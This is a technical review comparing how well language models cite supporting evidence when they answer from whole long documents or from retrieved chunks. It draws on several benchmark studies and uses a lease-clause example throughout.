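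| | Llama-3.1-70B | 59.2 | 51.7 | 47.5 | 63.4, 62.9 |
| Questions on several documents | GPT-4o | 65.7 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 95.7, 89.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 67.5 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 89.4, 85.3 |
| Summaries of government reports | GPT-4o | 56.7 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 23.1, 20.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 57.6 | 43.6 | 17.6 | 25.4, 21.6 |

Tang and colleagues describe GPT-4o as relatively stable. That is true of the questions on several documents, but on the stories its citation F1 fell by almost half while its answers stayed as good as before. On summaries, Llama-3.1-70B's citation score fell by two thirds and its answer score fell much less. A developer who tests only the answers on longer documents could easily miss such a decline.

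### Two facts in up to a million characters

Banerjee and colleagues have tested newer models than these 2024 ones, on much longer texts. They hide two sentences in a text made from books, from 10,000 to a million characters long. One sentence reads, "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The other describes brandade as a fish-based dish made with salted cod. They then ask the model which character can't eat brandade, and a complete citation must include both sentences.

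| Model | Cited the fact about the character | Cited the fact about the food or drink |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

The low figures in the last column should be interpreted carefully because the second fact is general knowledge. A model that learned about brandade in training needs only the line about Stuart to answer. The prompt requires the model to cite every line its answer is based on, so omitting the brandade line could be accurate, although the prompt also requires the model to use only the text. When Banerjee and colleagues used invented facts about companies instead, all the frontier models they tested gave the right answer and cited both lines in at least 98% of trials. Those texts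 were also shorter, at only 10,000 characters, which may have helped.

Prior knowledge can't explain every failure to cite. No model could know in advance that Stuart is vegan, yet Sonnet 4.5 failed to cite the line that says so in about a third of cases. This was true even though it wasn't tested on the longest texts, which didn't fit in its context window.

Planted sentences also stand out from the text around them, which real evidence usually doesn't. Banerjee and colleagues therefore used 50 questions about news articles, each with two to four gold facts in different articles, and gave the models about 58,000 tokens of text. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly but cited all the gold lines for only 36%. The corresponding figures were 78% and 40% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 82% and 10% for Sonnet 4.5. Gaps in the gold evidence may explain some of the low citation scores. Even so,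 nearly perfect citation of planted facts is clearly a poor guide to citation in ordinary text.

Asking for citations affected the answers differently here than in 2024. On the news questions, it raised correct answers from 68% to 82% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 82% to 86% for GPT-5, but lowered them from 80% to 78% for Gemini 3 Flash. With only 50 questions, the change was two questions for GPT-5 and one for Gemini 3 Flash. On the book texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the Sonnet and Gemini models gained between 9 and 19 points when they had to cite. GPT-4o still did worse, with its accuracy on the harder questions at 200,000 characters falling from 87.5% to 43.8%, although each figure comes from only 16 trials.

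Banerjee and colleagues think that citing can help a model reason. Their output format may contribute to this, since the model writes the line numbers before the answer and so has to find the evidence first. In LongBench-Cite, the citations come after each statement. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of this order separately, but a developer could do so easily.

### When the text contradicts common knowledge

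In another version of the test, the second fact is false. For example, a line describes falafel as chickpeas mixed with minced lamb, and the model is asked who can't eat it. According to the text, the answer is the vegan. A model that relies on what it learned in training should object that falafel is normally vegan.

GLM-5.2 had a relatively small drop. Its share of correct answers fell from 79% to 72%, and its share of answers that were correct and cited both lines fell from 73% to 70%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept most of their correct answers but more often failed to cite both lines. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the two Claude Sonnet models dropped more sharply, again mainly in the share of answers that were correct and cited both lines. GPT-OSS-120B's share of correct answers fell from 28% to 8%.

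A model that answers correctly here without citing the false line can't have learned the falsehood in training, but it could have guessed. If only one character in the text has a dietary restriction, that character is the obvious answer to any question about who can't eat something. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the line.

This matters for contracts and company rules, which people often consult because the terms may be unusual. Suppose most leases let a tenant give notice at any time. A model might answer from that usual rule and cite sentence 12, which agrees with it, even though sentence 31 makes this lease an exception.

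### Page images and newer models

*MMLongCite* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5, on up to 128,000 tokens of page images, photographs and video. Each image or frame has its own number, so a citation usually points to a whole page. Citing a page is easier than finding the right sentence, but it is similar to what happens when somebody uploads a scanned report.

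On questions about a single long document, Gemini 3 Pro had similar scores for citation F1 (83.4) and correctness (80.9), as did the largest Qwen3.5 model (71.3 and 72.0). Smaller models had a wider gap between the two. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 35.2 for correctness but only 5.9 for citation F1.

Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't always improve its citations. For one version of MiMo-VL-7B, a small model from Xiaomi, it raised correctness from 55.3 to 61.6 but lowered citation F1 from 48.7 to 39.2. For the larger GLM-4.6V, it improved both. A developer who turns reasoning on should rescore the citations as well as the answers. Zhou and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT models because their limits on the number of images per request were too low for the test.

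### Which evidence goes uncited

Most of these scores can't separate a bad citation from a bad answer, because no passage can support an answer that the document contradicts. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) address this in *Citation Failure in LLMs* with a test called CiteControl, in which every question has a known answer and known evidence. This lets them take only the questions that a model answered correctly and measure how much of the known evidence it cited.

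Ten open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, answered questions that each came with about 20 short documents. This is far less text than a long report contains, so the errors have more to do with the kind of evidence than with length.

When one document contained the whole answer, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited over 95% of the evidence, whether the document stated the answer word for word or the model had to infer a "yes" or "no" from it. Models cited less of the evidence when an answer depended on several documents. On questions that chain two to four facts together, Qwen3-32B cited 74% of the evidence and Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%, even though these figures include only correct answers.

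One of their example questions is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. Models usually cite the document with the date, because the date appears in the answer. They are more likely to omit the one about the capital, which they needed only to identify the city. In general, recall was highest for the document that contained the answer and much lower for documents needed for earlier steps.

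The document with the answer may even lead models to overlook the others. Some questions were about the time between two events, so neither document contained the answer itself. Most models cited the evidence for these questions more completely than for two-step questions where one document contained the answer.

Contracts have many such early links, especially definitions. Suppose sentence 3 of the lease defined the "first year" as starting when the tenant moves in, not when the lease is signed. A tenant who signed 14 months ago and moved in eight months ago would still be in the first year only because of that definition, so the answer depends on sentence 3. Judging by CiteControl, a model might well answer correctly and cite sentences 12 and 31 but not sentence 3.

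A search run after the model answers can help find missing citations. Buchmann and Gurevych gave a search model the question and the correct answer. It found the earliest links in the longest chains more often than any of the language models cited them, but it did worse than several language models at finding the document that contained the answer. They also found that combining a model's own citations with those from other methods, including search, often gave more complete evidence than either alone. A developer could use the search results as suggested citations and have the model confirm each one.

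### Failures to look for

Incomplete evidence is the most common problem in these studies, and an average over mostly simple questions can hide it. Developers should include test questions whose answers need support from two or three separate sentences, including definitions and exceptions, and count how often the model cites every sentence needed.

Sometimes the model finds the right part of the document but cites the wrong sentence, perhaps the one before or after. Strict scoring treats this like a citation to an unrelated page, although a reader who sees the surrounding text will often find the support. To detect this problem, a developer can add one sentence on each side of every citation and score the answers again. If recall rises sharply, the model is finding the right passage but citing the wrong sentences within it, and the numbering or sentence splitting may be at fault. Long snippets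 like GPT-4o's can hide the same problem, because a six-sentence range can include the right sentence even when the model hasn't located it exactly.

The hardest failure to detect is an answer from memory with a citation attached. In one sample from Tang and colleagues, the question is where the quarterback on the cover of the video game *Madden NFL 06* played college basketball. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers Syracuse University, names Donovan McNabb and cites a single passage from his biography. If that passage doesn't mention the game, the output doesn't show whether the model read about the cover elsewhere in the text and failed to cite it, or already knew who was on it.

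Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish text that supports an answer from text that influenced it, and a citation indicates only support. Tang and colleagues found that two models' correct citations tended to coincide with high attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) to the cited chunks. But they measured attention while the model was writing the citation, so the result doesn't show where the answer came from. A developer can test that by editing the document. If they change sentence 12 to require five months' notice and the model still answers "three months" while citing sentence 12, the answer didn't come from the lease.

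## Citing from retrieved chunks

When a model answers from retrieved chunks, a citation can go wrong before the model reads anything, because splitting the source into chunks and ranking them can each lose information that a reader needs to check the answer. Mapping the model's labels back to places in the document can also lose this information.

### Cutting the source

The simplest chunking method cuts the text after a fixed number of words or characters, even in the middle of a sentence. Suppose one chunk of the lease ends "The right to end this lease by notice does not apply" and the next begins "during the first year." A model that receives only the earlier chunk will conclude that a tenant can never leave by giving notice, and the words it cites will support that conclusion.

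Developers often overlap the chunks to prevent this, as *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking* (2026) describes. Each chunk repeats the end of the previous one, so a sentence cut off in one chunk can appear whole in the next. This only works if the overlap is long enough. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system with an overlap of ten characters. The typical overlap is 100 to 200 characters, so the shorter one probably caused problems at the cuts. Overlap also puts some sentences in two chunks, and a model may cite both copies. Software should remove these duplicates before anyone reads or scores the answer.

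Cutting only between sentences keeps each sentence whole but can still separate a pronoun from its noun. Suppose sentence 16 of the lease requires a signed notice and sentence 17 reads, "It must reach the landlord by post." With eight sentences per chunk, a cut falls between them. A reader who sees only the second chunk can't tell what has to arrive by post. Smaller chunks create more cuts like this, and Wang and colleagues argue that very small units break the links between sentences even when the search returns the right ones.

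*Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of chemistry texts, tests a method that divides each section separately, so no chunk spans two sections. The method also leaves glossaries, lists of abbreviations, references and acknowledgments out of the search. Leaving out definitions could be a serious mistake with a contract, where the meaning of "first year" may depend on a definition at the back. Another method, semantic chunking, splits the text where the meaning changes. *Knowledge Compression via Question Generation* (2025) reports a finding by Qu and colleagues that the basic version of semantic chunking improves retrieval only occasionally and needs much more computing.

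### Ranking the chunks

The search usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| × |*c*|)

Here *q* and *c* are the embeddings of the question and the chunk. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. It measures how similar the two texts are, not whether the chunk helps answer the question. A search on the lease question can therefore return the sentences about a departing tenant's keys but miss sentence 31, which mentions neither leaving nor months.

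Small differences in wording can also affect the ranking. When Banerjee and colleagues reworded their planted sentence about Stuart, the vegan, to remove the word "he", its similarity to the question rose slightly for most of the ten names they tried. Changing the name alone also affected the score. In a long text, many lines have nearly the same score, so a small change can push the right one out of the top *k*.

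The search also can't use a title or date that isn't in the chunk. If a letting agency has hundreds of leases with almost identical notice clauses, a chunk from the wrong lease may match the question just as well as one from the right lease. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, tested a standard search on 362 documents with questions about non-disclosure agreements. Over 95% of the chunks it returned came from the wrong document. That figure counts every chunk returned, so some searches may also have found the right passage, but a model could still cite a chunk from the wrong contract.

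### Labels that lead back to the words

Xu and colleagues number the ten retrieved passages and require one to three of those numbers after each sentence that makes a factual claim. Their software discards any other number. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of AI search, describes a similar check that uses a separate table for each run to map every label to its source, because the second passage for one question may be the seventh for the next. If an answer has no valid citation, the system asks the model once to repair it.

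These checks catch a label that doesn't exist, but not a real label that points to the wrong chunk. Even a correct label may lead only to a chunk, so a reader confirming the notice period has to look through sentences 9 to 16. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this by numbering every sentence inside the chunks, and they also put the article's title above each chunk. If the software also stores each sentence's position in the original, the citation can open the document there, so the reader can see the surrounding text. The system in *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) records each document's title, authors and year when the document enters the collection, and gives every chunk an identifier linked to its document.

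Page numbers are less reliable because documents change. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026), the reference page numbers for four of the five test documents didn't match the text, and at least one of the four had changed since its original edition. The stored position should therefore include the document's version. Software can also look for the right page near the cited one, but a wider search makes more mistakes. When *AtomCite* (2026) widened the search from one page on either side to five, the precision of its repairs fell from 91.8% to 86.9%.

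### The missing exception

The answer about the lease can be wrong even when all of these steps work as intended. If the search returns sentence 12 but not sentence 31, the chunk is still intact, the label is still exact, and the cited text still supports the wrong answer, "Yes, three months' notice is enough."

The result would be less harmful if the search had also missed sentence 12. The model would have no rule about leaving, so it might reply that it found no answer, and the tenant would know to look elsewhere. When only the exception is missing, the retrieved text looks complete. Support scores don't reflect the error either, so to detect it a developer needs gold evidence chosen before the search, or a judge that has the whole lease.

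Contracts are especially prone to this problem. Reuter and colleagues point out that an exception clause may depend on definitions much earlier in the document, and that ordinary chunking cuts such connections. When a retrieved clause begins "Subject to clause 9", software can fetch clause 9 too, but sentence 12 of the lease has no such pointer. A second search that includes the draft answer, as in post-hoc citation, might still find the exception. The developer could also search for exceptions to the rule the draft relies on.

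Sometimes a model fills a gap in the retrieved text from memory. Xu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that compares two network devices, a hub and a switch, when the passages support only the part about the hub. Even the best available citation leaves the part about the switch unsupported, and it may lead the reader to trust the whole sentence. They argue that such a sentence should never get the highest rating.

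### How often the search finds everything

Banerjee and colleagues measured retrieval coverage on all 2,255 answerable questions in MultiHop-RAG, the source of their 50 questions about news articles. They split the 609 articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and recorded which gold facts the search returned.

| Chunks retrieved | Questions with at least one gold fact | Questions with every gold fact |
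|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

With ten retrieved chunks, the model nearly always has something relevant to cite but rarely has everything it needs. The chunks contained all the necessary evidence for only 8% of the questions that require the model to infer a link between articles.

Probability explains much of the gap. If a search finds each fact half the time, independently of the others, it finds at least one of two facts in 75% of cases but both in only 25%. With four facts, the figures are 94% and 6%. A developer who measures only whether the search found something relevant will therefore greatly overestimate how often it finds every fact needed, especially for questions that need more facts.

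A larger embedding model raised full coverage with ten chunks only from 18% to 19%. With 200 chunks, full coverage reached 90% on a sample of 50 questions, but that many chunks can total 51,000 tokens, and many ordinary documents would fit whole in that space. The questions were written to combine separate articles, so these figures probably understate coverage for simple questions about one contract.

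For the second measurement, Banerjee and colleagues used their book texts with planted facts, which are based on an earlier test called NoLiMa. They embedded each line separately and found the smallest *k* that returned all the necessary evidence for every question. Two-hop questions, like the one about brandade, need an extra step of reasoning.

| Length of source (characters) | Text needed for one-hop questions | Text needed for two-hop questions |
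|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 350 | 1,956 |
| 100,000 | 2,452 | 20,567 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,910 | 202,412 |

For two-hop questions, the search had to return about a fifth of the source at each of these lengths, so a fixed limit of ten chunks becomes less adequate as the document grows. This measure is strict because the hardest question determines *k* for all the others. A system that could tolerate a few misses would need less text.

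A reranker is a second model that re-sorts the passages from the first search by relevance to the question. In one book of a million characters, adding a reranker cut the text needed for two-hop questions from about 217,000 characters to about 21,000. Matching words instead of embeddings required about 266,000. The reranker also ranked the evidence for one-hop questions first at every length. But two-hop questions still needed 149 lines from the longest version, far more than the five or ten chunks that many systems pass to the model.

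### Whether better retrieval improves citations

A model can cite only the passages it is given, and it may still fail to cite the relevant ones. Xu and colleagues tested how better retrieval affects citations. For two sets of questions with long answers, ASQA and ELI5, they replaced the original passages with a reranked selection that included many more of the relevant ones. This often improved citation quality, whether they counted every statement that needed a citation or only the statements that had one.

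The researchers couldn't rerun the search for a third set, MS MARCO, so they removed every passage that people hadn't marked as relevant. Citation quality didn't improve, probably because a model can ignore a few irrelevant passages but can't cite a relevant one it never received. However, they tested the two changes on different questions and sources, so the comparison isn't clean. The MS MARCO test also started with only ten passages, so it doesn't show that irrelevant text is harmless in larger amounts.

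Results from Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a model given more chunks may not cite the additional evidence in them. As they increased the number of chunks from 4 to 200, the share of questions for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited all the retrieved gold facts fell from 30% to 14%. For GPT-5 it fell from 38% to 30%, and for Gemini 3 Flash it was 28% with both 4 and 200 chunks. Part of the decline comes from the scoring, because when a search returns more gold facts, the model has to cite more of them to get credit. Still, a developer who raises *k* to improve coverage should check that the model cites the additional evidence. Adding a reranker is safer because it can improve coverage without lengthening the prompt.

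### Restoring the lost context

A developer can restore some of the context lost in chunking. The simplest way is to search small chunks but also give the model the sentences on either side of each retrieved chunk. That would solve the problem with "It must reach the landlord by post", but it wouldn't connect sentence 12 to sentence 31 because they are too far apart.

Another way is to add information about the document to each chunk before embedding it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with questions that referred to a research paper by its author or a few words of its title, which the paper's paragraphs often don't mention. Adding the title to every paragraph in the search index raised full coverage with ten chunks from 43.5% to 61.0% of 200 questions. The share of gold paragraphs found rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The answers also improved, with the prompt's format unchanged, but the results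 for this change don't include citation scores.

Reuter and colleagues add a document summary of about 150 characters to every chunk, which takes only one extra model call per document. This greatly reduced the number of chunks retrieved from the wrong document and increased the share of relevant text that the search found. A general summary worked better than one designed with legal experts. They measured only retrieval, so it isn't clear how much citations would improve.

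*Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) describes a more detailed version for banks' financial statements. A model writes a note of 50 to 100 tokens for each chunk, explaining how the chunk fits into the document, and the software uses the headings to find the right context in very long files. For the lease, a note such as "Exception to the tenant's right to end the lease by notice" would make sentence 31 easier to find. But the note isn't part of the lease, so if the model can cite it, a reader may check the answer against another model's words. The developer should keep the notes in the search index, or show them to the model but forbid it to cite them.

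Banerjee and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested whether restored context improves citations. They retrieved three paragraphs from a pool of 11 research papers and presented them in two ways. The plain version put a line with the paper's title above each paragraph. The structured version grouped the paragraphs by paper, added the abstracts and marked where text was missing. At first the structured version scored worse, partly because about 44% of its citations pointed to titles or abstracts, which the gold evidence never includes. They then told the models to cite only the body of the paper and got these evidence F1 scores on 50 questions:

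| Model | Plain chunks | Structured, with abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.543 | 0.607 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.653 | 0.567 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.653 | 0.610 |

The structured version helped two models and hurt three. With so few questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 refused ten of the 12 unanswerable questions with plain chunks but only seven with the structured version. If the score counts a refusal without citations as correct, this would account for much of Sonnet 4.5's drop.

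The evidence is therefore stronger for adding titles to the search index than for adding abstracts to the prompt, and a developer can do either without the other.

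## The two setups tested on the same questions

Several studies have given the same questions to a model in both setups. The answers were usually better when the model had the whole document, but the citation results differ. Two studies from 2024 found that retrieved text improved the citations, and a third found that this depended on the model. Of two studies from 2026, one found far more complete citations with the whole document, and the other produced evidence scores that are hard to interpret.

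### Short documents and the models of 2024

Buchmann and colleagues compared the five arrangements described earlier on six datasets of fairly short documents. The table leaves out reduced post-hoc citation. It shows average evidence quality, measured by evidence F1 on three datasets and citation recall on the other three.

| Model | Full document, model cites | Ten retrieved segments, model cites | Retrieve, then read | Full document, search adds evidence afterwards |
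|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 44.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on these tasks | 68.3 | 67.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 32.0 | 44.5 | 46.2 |
| Longchat-7B | 10.5 | 17.2 | 36.3 | 40.5 |

GPT-4 scored higher with the full document than with ten segments, but almost all of the gap comes from one dataset of clinical trial reports, where it scored 64 with the full document and 49 with the segments. Without that dataset, the averages are 59.6 with the full document and 58.6 with the segments. GPT-4 answered at most 100 questions per dataset, and every result in the study comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be chance.

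The two 7B models did much better when a search chose the evidence, mainly because they could hardly cite on their own. On government reports, Mistral's support score was 0 when it had to cite from the full document and 63 when a search added the evidence afterwards. Buchmann and colleagues think these models were too poor at following instructions to extract evidence. Size alone doesn't explain the problem, since Flan-T5-XL is also small and had the highest scores after training.

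Retrieve-then-read scored poorly with the stronger models, partly because it has to cite everything the search returned, usually two segments. The clinical trial questions have an average of 1.1 gold paragraphs. If only one of two cited paragraphs is right, precision is 1/2 and F1 can't exceed 2/3. GPT-4 scored 31 there, far below that limit, so the search must often have missed the right paragraph as well. A better search method would probably have been hard to find, since the researchers tried five and kept the best one for each task and arrangement.

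On the questions about research papers, GPT-4's answers were better supported but less correct when it used two retrieved paragraphs instead of the full paper. With the retrieved paragraphs, 83% of its answers had full support, compared with 76% with the full paper, but its answer score was 56, compared with 68. It was also worse at recognising which questions had no answer (56 against 71). The support score leaves out refusals, so the 83% covers only the questions that GPT-4 answered.

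Across all six datasets, GPT-4's answers averaged 55.0 with the full document, 53.2 with ten segments and 49.0 with retrieve-then-read. Ignoring tiny differences, Mistral was the only model that answered best with ten segments when it cited for itself (41.5, against 39.8 with the full document). Buchmann and colleagues think broken connections within the shortened documents may explain why a shorter input didn't generally help.

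### Longer documents, and the same answers cited twice

Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on LongBench-Cite, with one model, GLM-4. The retrieved text was either the 40 best-matching sentences or the 40 best-matching chunks of 128 tokens. In half the arrangements, the model cited while it wrote. In the other half, it first answered from the whole document and then added citations, either from the whole document or from text found by searching with the finished answer. The last column is the average of the correctness scores for the five parts of the test.

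| When the model cited | Text it cited from | Source unit | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While writing | Whole document | Sentence | 65.4 | 169 | 73.7 |
| While writing | Retrieved | Sentence | 79.1 | 48 | 62.2 |
| While writing | Whole document | Chunk | 51.6 | 128 | 73.2 |
| While writing | Retrieved | Chunk | 72.5 | 128 | 67.3 |
| Afterwards | Whole document | Sentence | 57.3 | 147 | 77.2 |
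| Afterwards | Retrieved | Sentence | 62.8 | 48 | 77.2 |
| Afterwards | Whole document | Chunk | 47.3 | 128 | 77.2 |
| Afterwards | Retrieved | Chunk | 63.8 | 128 | 77.2 |

Retrieved text gave better citations in all four pairs. With sentences, the cited snippets were also less than a third as long, so the higher scores didn't come from citing more text.

When the model cited while writing, its citations improved but its answers got worse. Correctness fell most on summaries of government reports, from 59.4 to 29.0 with 40 retrieved sentences, even though citation F1 was 91.1, the highest in the whole test. A request for a summary gives the search nothing specific to match, and 40 sentences are only a small part of a report of nearly 9,000 words, so the model supported what it wrote but left out most of the important content.

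A model with less text may also write simpler statements, which are easier to support. That can't explain the results in the second half of the table, where the answers were identical and only the text available for citing changed. F1 still rose from 47.3 to 63.8 with chunks, and by 5.5 points with sentences. GLM-4 was therefore better at finding support for a given statement when it had less text to look through. However, the search used the finished answer, and a search with only the question would probably have found less of the evidence.

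These results suggest a compromise: the model could answer from the whole document but cite from a smaller selection. Zhang and colleagues built a version called CoF ("coarse to fine"). After the model has answered, a search finds relevant chunks and the model selects those that support each statement. The software then adds the neighbouring chunks, so that no sentence is cut off, and the model picks out the supporting sentences. Citation F1 was 65.8, almost the same as when GLM-4 cited from the whole document while writing. But the citations were about half as long (89 tokens against 169), and the answers' correctness score did not drop. However, the user has to wait for several extra steps.

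The study tested only one model. It also scored citations by whether they supported the statement, so it couldn't detect evidence that the search had missed.

Tang and colleagues tested retrieval on more models but in fewer arrangements. In six of their 11 tasks, they gave each of five models only the 32 segments that best matched the question, about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in total. This could be nearly all of the shortest texts but was a sixth or less of the longest.

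Citations improved significantly when models answered from retrieved chunks, most clearly for the open models. Llama-3.1-70B did as well as GPT-4o or better, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also improved notably. Answers got slightly worse overall, which the researchers attribute to context that the search left out. The models cited the same kind of segment in both setups, so segment size can't explain the improvement in citations.

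All three studies used models that are now old. They show that giving a model less text could improve its citations in 2024, but newer models may find evidence in long texts more reliably.

### Research papers and newer models

Banerjee and colleagues ran the closest comparison with recent models, using 11 research papers. The model received either all 11 papers or three paragraphs from them, with the paragraphs given as plain chunks or in the structured form with abstracts. GPT-5 graded each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The answer scores and refusals below cover the 38 answerable questions, and evidence F1 covers all 50.

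| Model | Answer score: whole papers, better retrieved version | Refusals: whole papers, plain chunks | Evidence F1: whole papers, plain chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605, 0.553 | 16%, 32% | 0.415, 0.543 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671, 0.539 | 13%, 24% | 0.433, 0.560 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697, 0.566 | 13%, 32% | 0.488, 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592, 0.513 | 18%, 37% | 0.351, 0.653 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658, 0.539 | 16%, 40% | 0.507, 0.653 |

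All five models answered better with the whole papers, by 0.05 to 0.13. With 38 questions, the smallest lead is only two correct answers. A larger test with three open models and 150 answerable questions gives more confidence. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.701 with the whole papers and 0.537 with the better retrieved version, and GLM-5.2 scored 0.735 and 0.477. The difference for the smaller Nemotron model, 0.523 against 0.450, is about the size of the margin of error.

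Every model's evidence scores were higher with retrieved chunks, but the scores probably include credit for refusals, so they may not reflect better citations. Sonnet 4.5 refused 14 of the 38 answerable questions with plain chunks, and a refusal normally has no citations. If those 14 scored 0, the other 24 answers would need an average evidence F1 of at least 0.86 to produce the overall score of 0.653, even with full marks on all 12 unanswerable questions. Gemini 3 Flash would need an average of 0.90. Neither average is likely, since the two models scored 0.351 and 0.507 respectively with the whole papers.

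This may be because the gold evidence included only paragraphs that the search had returned, as in the researchers' test on news articles. After a failed search, the gold list would be empty, and a refusal without citations would match it perfectly. The two GPT models' scores don't need this explanation, but the same scoring rule would have affected them. The evidence scores are therefore a weak basis for preferring either setup.

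### News articles and the joint score

The same researchers found a larger difference on 50 questions about news articles. With ten retrieved chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With whole articles, they answered 86%, 82% and 78% correctly. But the two setups didn't have the same candidate articles, so the gap of 26 to 34 points includes accuracy lost in searching a large collection. Someone asking about a single contract wouldn't have that loss.

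The table shows the joint scores, which require both a right answer and complete evidence.

| | Whole articles | 4 chunks | 10 chunks | 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% | 34% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 26% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 26% | 14% | 20% |
| Search returned all the gold facts | | 14% | 28% | 90% |

GPT-5 scores highest with four chunks only because the gold list leaves out facts that the search missed. If the list included those facts, the joint score at four chunks couldn't exceed 14%, the share of questions for which the search found everything. That is half the 28% that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored with whole articles. Including the missed facts couldn't raise the scores in the table for ten and 200 chunks, which are already below 28%. Both models would therefore still have done better with whole articles, although GPT-5's lead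 over its ten-chunk result could be as small as one question. Sonnet 4.5 could have done better with either setup.

With 200 chunks, the retrieved text was almost as long as the whole articles, but the models answered four to six fewer of the 50 questions correctly (8 to 12 percentage points) than they did with the whole articles. The search missed at least one gold fact for five of the questions, which could account for nearly all of the gap, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that chunks are harder to use.

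The researchers also tested three open models on 200 news questions, where the margin of error is about 6 to 7 points. GLM-5.2 had a joint score of 30% with whole articles and 18% with ten chunks, a clear lead for whole articles even though the scoring rule favours retrieval. GPT-OSS-120B did better with chunks, scoring 9% compared with 2% for whole articles. It answered 54% of the questions correctly with whole articles, so its main problem was citing the evidence. Because of the scoring rule, it isn't clear how much retrieval helped it.

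### A clinical guideline

*The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion* (Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) compared the setups on a guideline for treating children with concussion. Such a guideline is a good test of citation because each recommendation has an identifier, and a doctor may need several for one patient. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions using either the full guideline or the top three or five recommendations from a search that weighted word matching and embeddings equally. Both setups used the same model, prompt and answer format.

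| Text the model received | Recall of required recommendations | Precision | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full guideline | 1.000 | 1.000 | 45 seconds |
| Three recommendations | 0.360 | 1.000 | 25 seconds |
| Five recommendations | 0.473 | 0.789 | 25 seconds |

With three recommendations, everything the model cited was relevant, but it cited only about a third of what the questions required. With five, recall improved but precision fell, because the model sometimes cited recommendations that weren't on the reference list.

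The perfect score for the full guideline needs some caution because of how the researchers made the reference lists. They started with the recommendations cited in older answers from their own chatbot, removed those that a clinician had called inapplicable and added those the clinician had called missing. The lists therefore omit anything that both the chatbot and the clinician overlooked. Only one clinician reviewed each question, so the researchers couldn't measure how well reviewers agreed. An exact match on all 52 questions is surprising for lists made this way. Issaoui and colleagues warn that the lists may partly reflect the older answers, so one possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 chose citations similarly to the older chatbot when it had the full guideline.

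The low recall with retrieval may also be due more to the number of recommendations retrieved than to the search. If a question requires eight recommendations, a system that receives three can't achieve a recall above 0.375, even with a perfect search. The researchers don't report how many each question required. They call the study a pilot and say they didn't tune the search, so the result is a warning against a small fixed limit and doesn't show how a well-designed search would perform.

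### How much the model and the length of the source explain

Model strength is the best-tested explanation for the disagreement. Buchmann and colleagues gave five models the same documents and search methods. Reducing the document to ten segments changed average evidence quality by +6.7 points for Longchat, +5.7 for Mistral, +3.8 for GPT-3.5, −0.8 for the trained Flan-T5-XL and −3.3 for GPT-4. The models that were worst at citing from a full document gained most from a shorter one. The 2024 results for open models and the 2026 results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B fit this pattern.

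It can't be the whole explanation, however. GLM-4 was a strong model by 2024 standards and cited from whole documents about as well as GPT-4o on LongBench-Cite, yet its citations still improved by 14 to 21 points with retrieved text.

GLM-4's texts were often longer, and added length can lower citation quality. When Tang and colleagues added irrelevant text to the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B's citation F1 on summaries fell from 57.1 with up to 8,000 tokens to 18.5 with 16,000 to 32,000. On questions about long conversations, it fell from 76.5 to 63.9, while GPT-4o's fell only from 78.1 to 72.2. Retrieval should therefore help more as texts get longer, at least for models that handle irrelevant text poorly.

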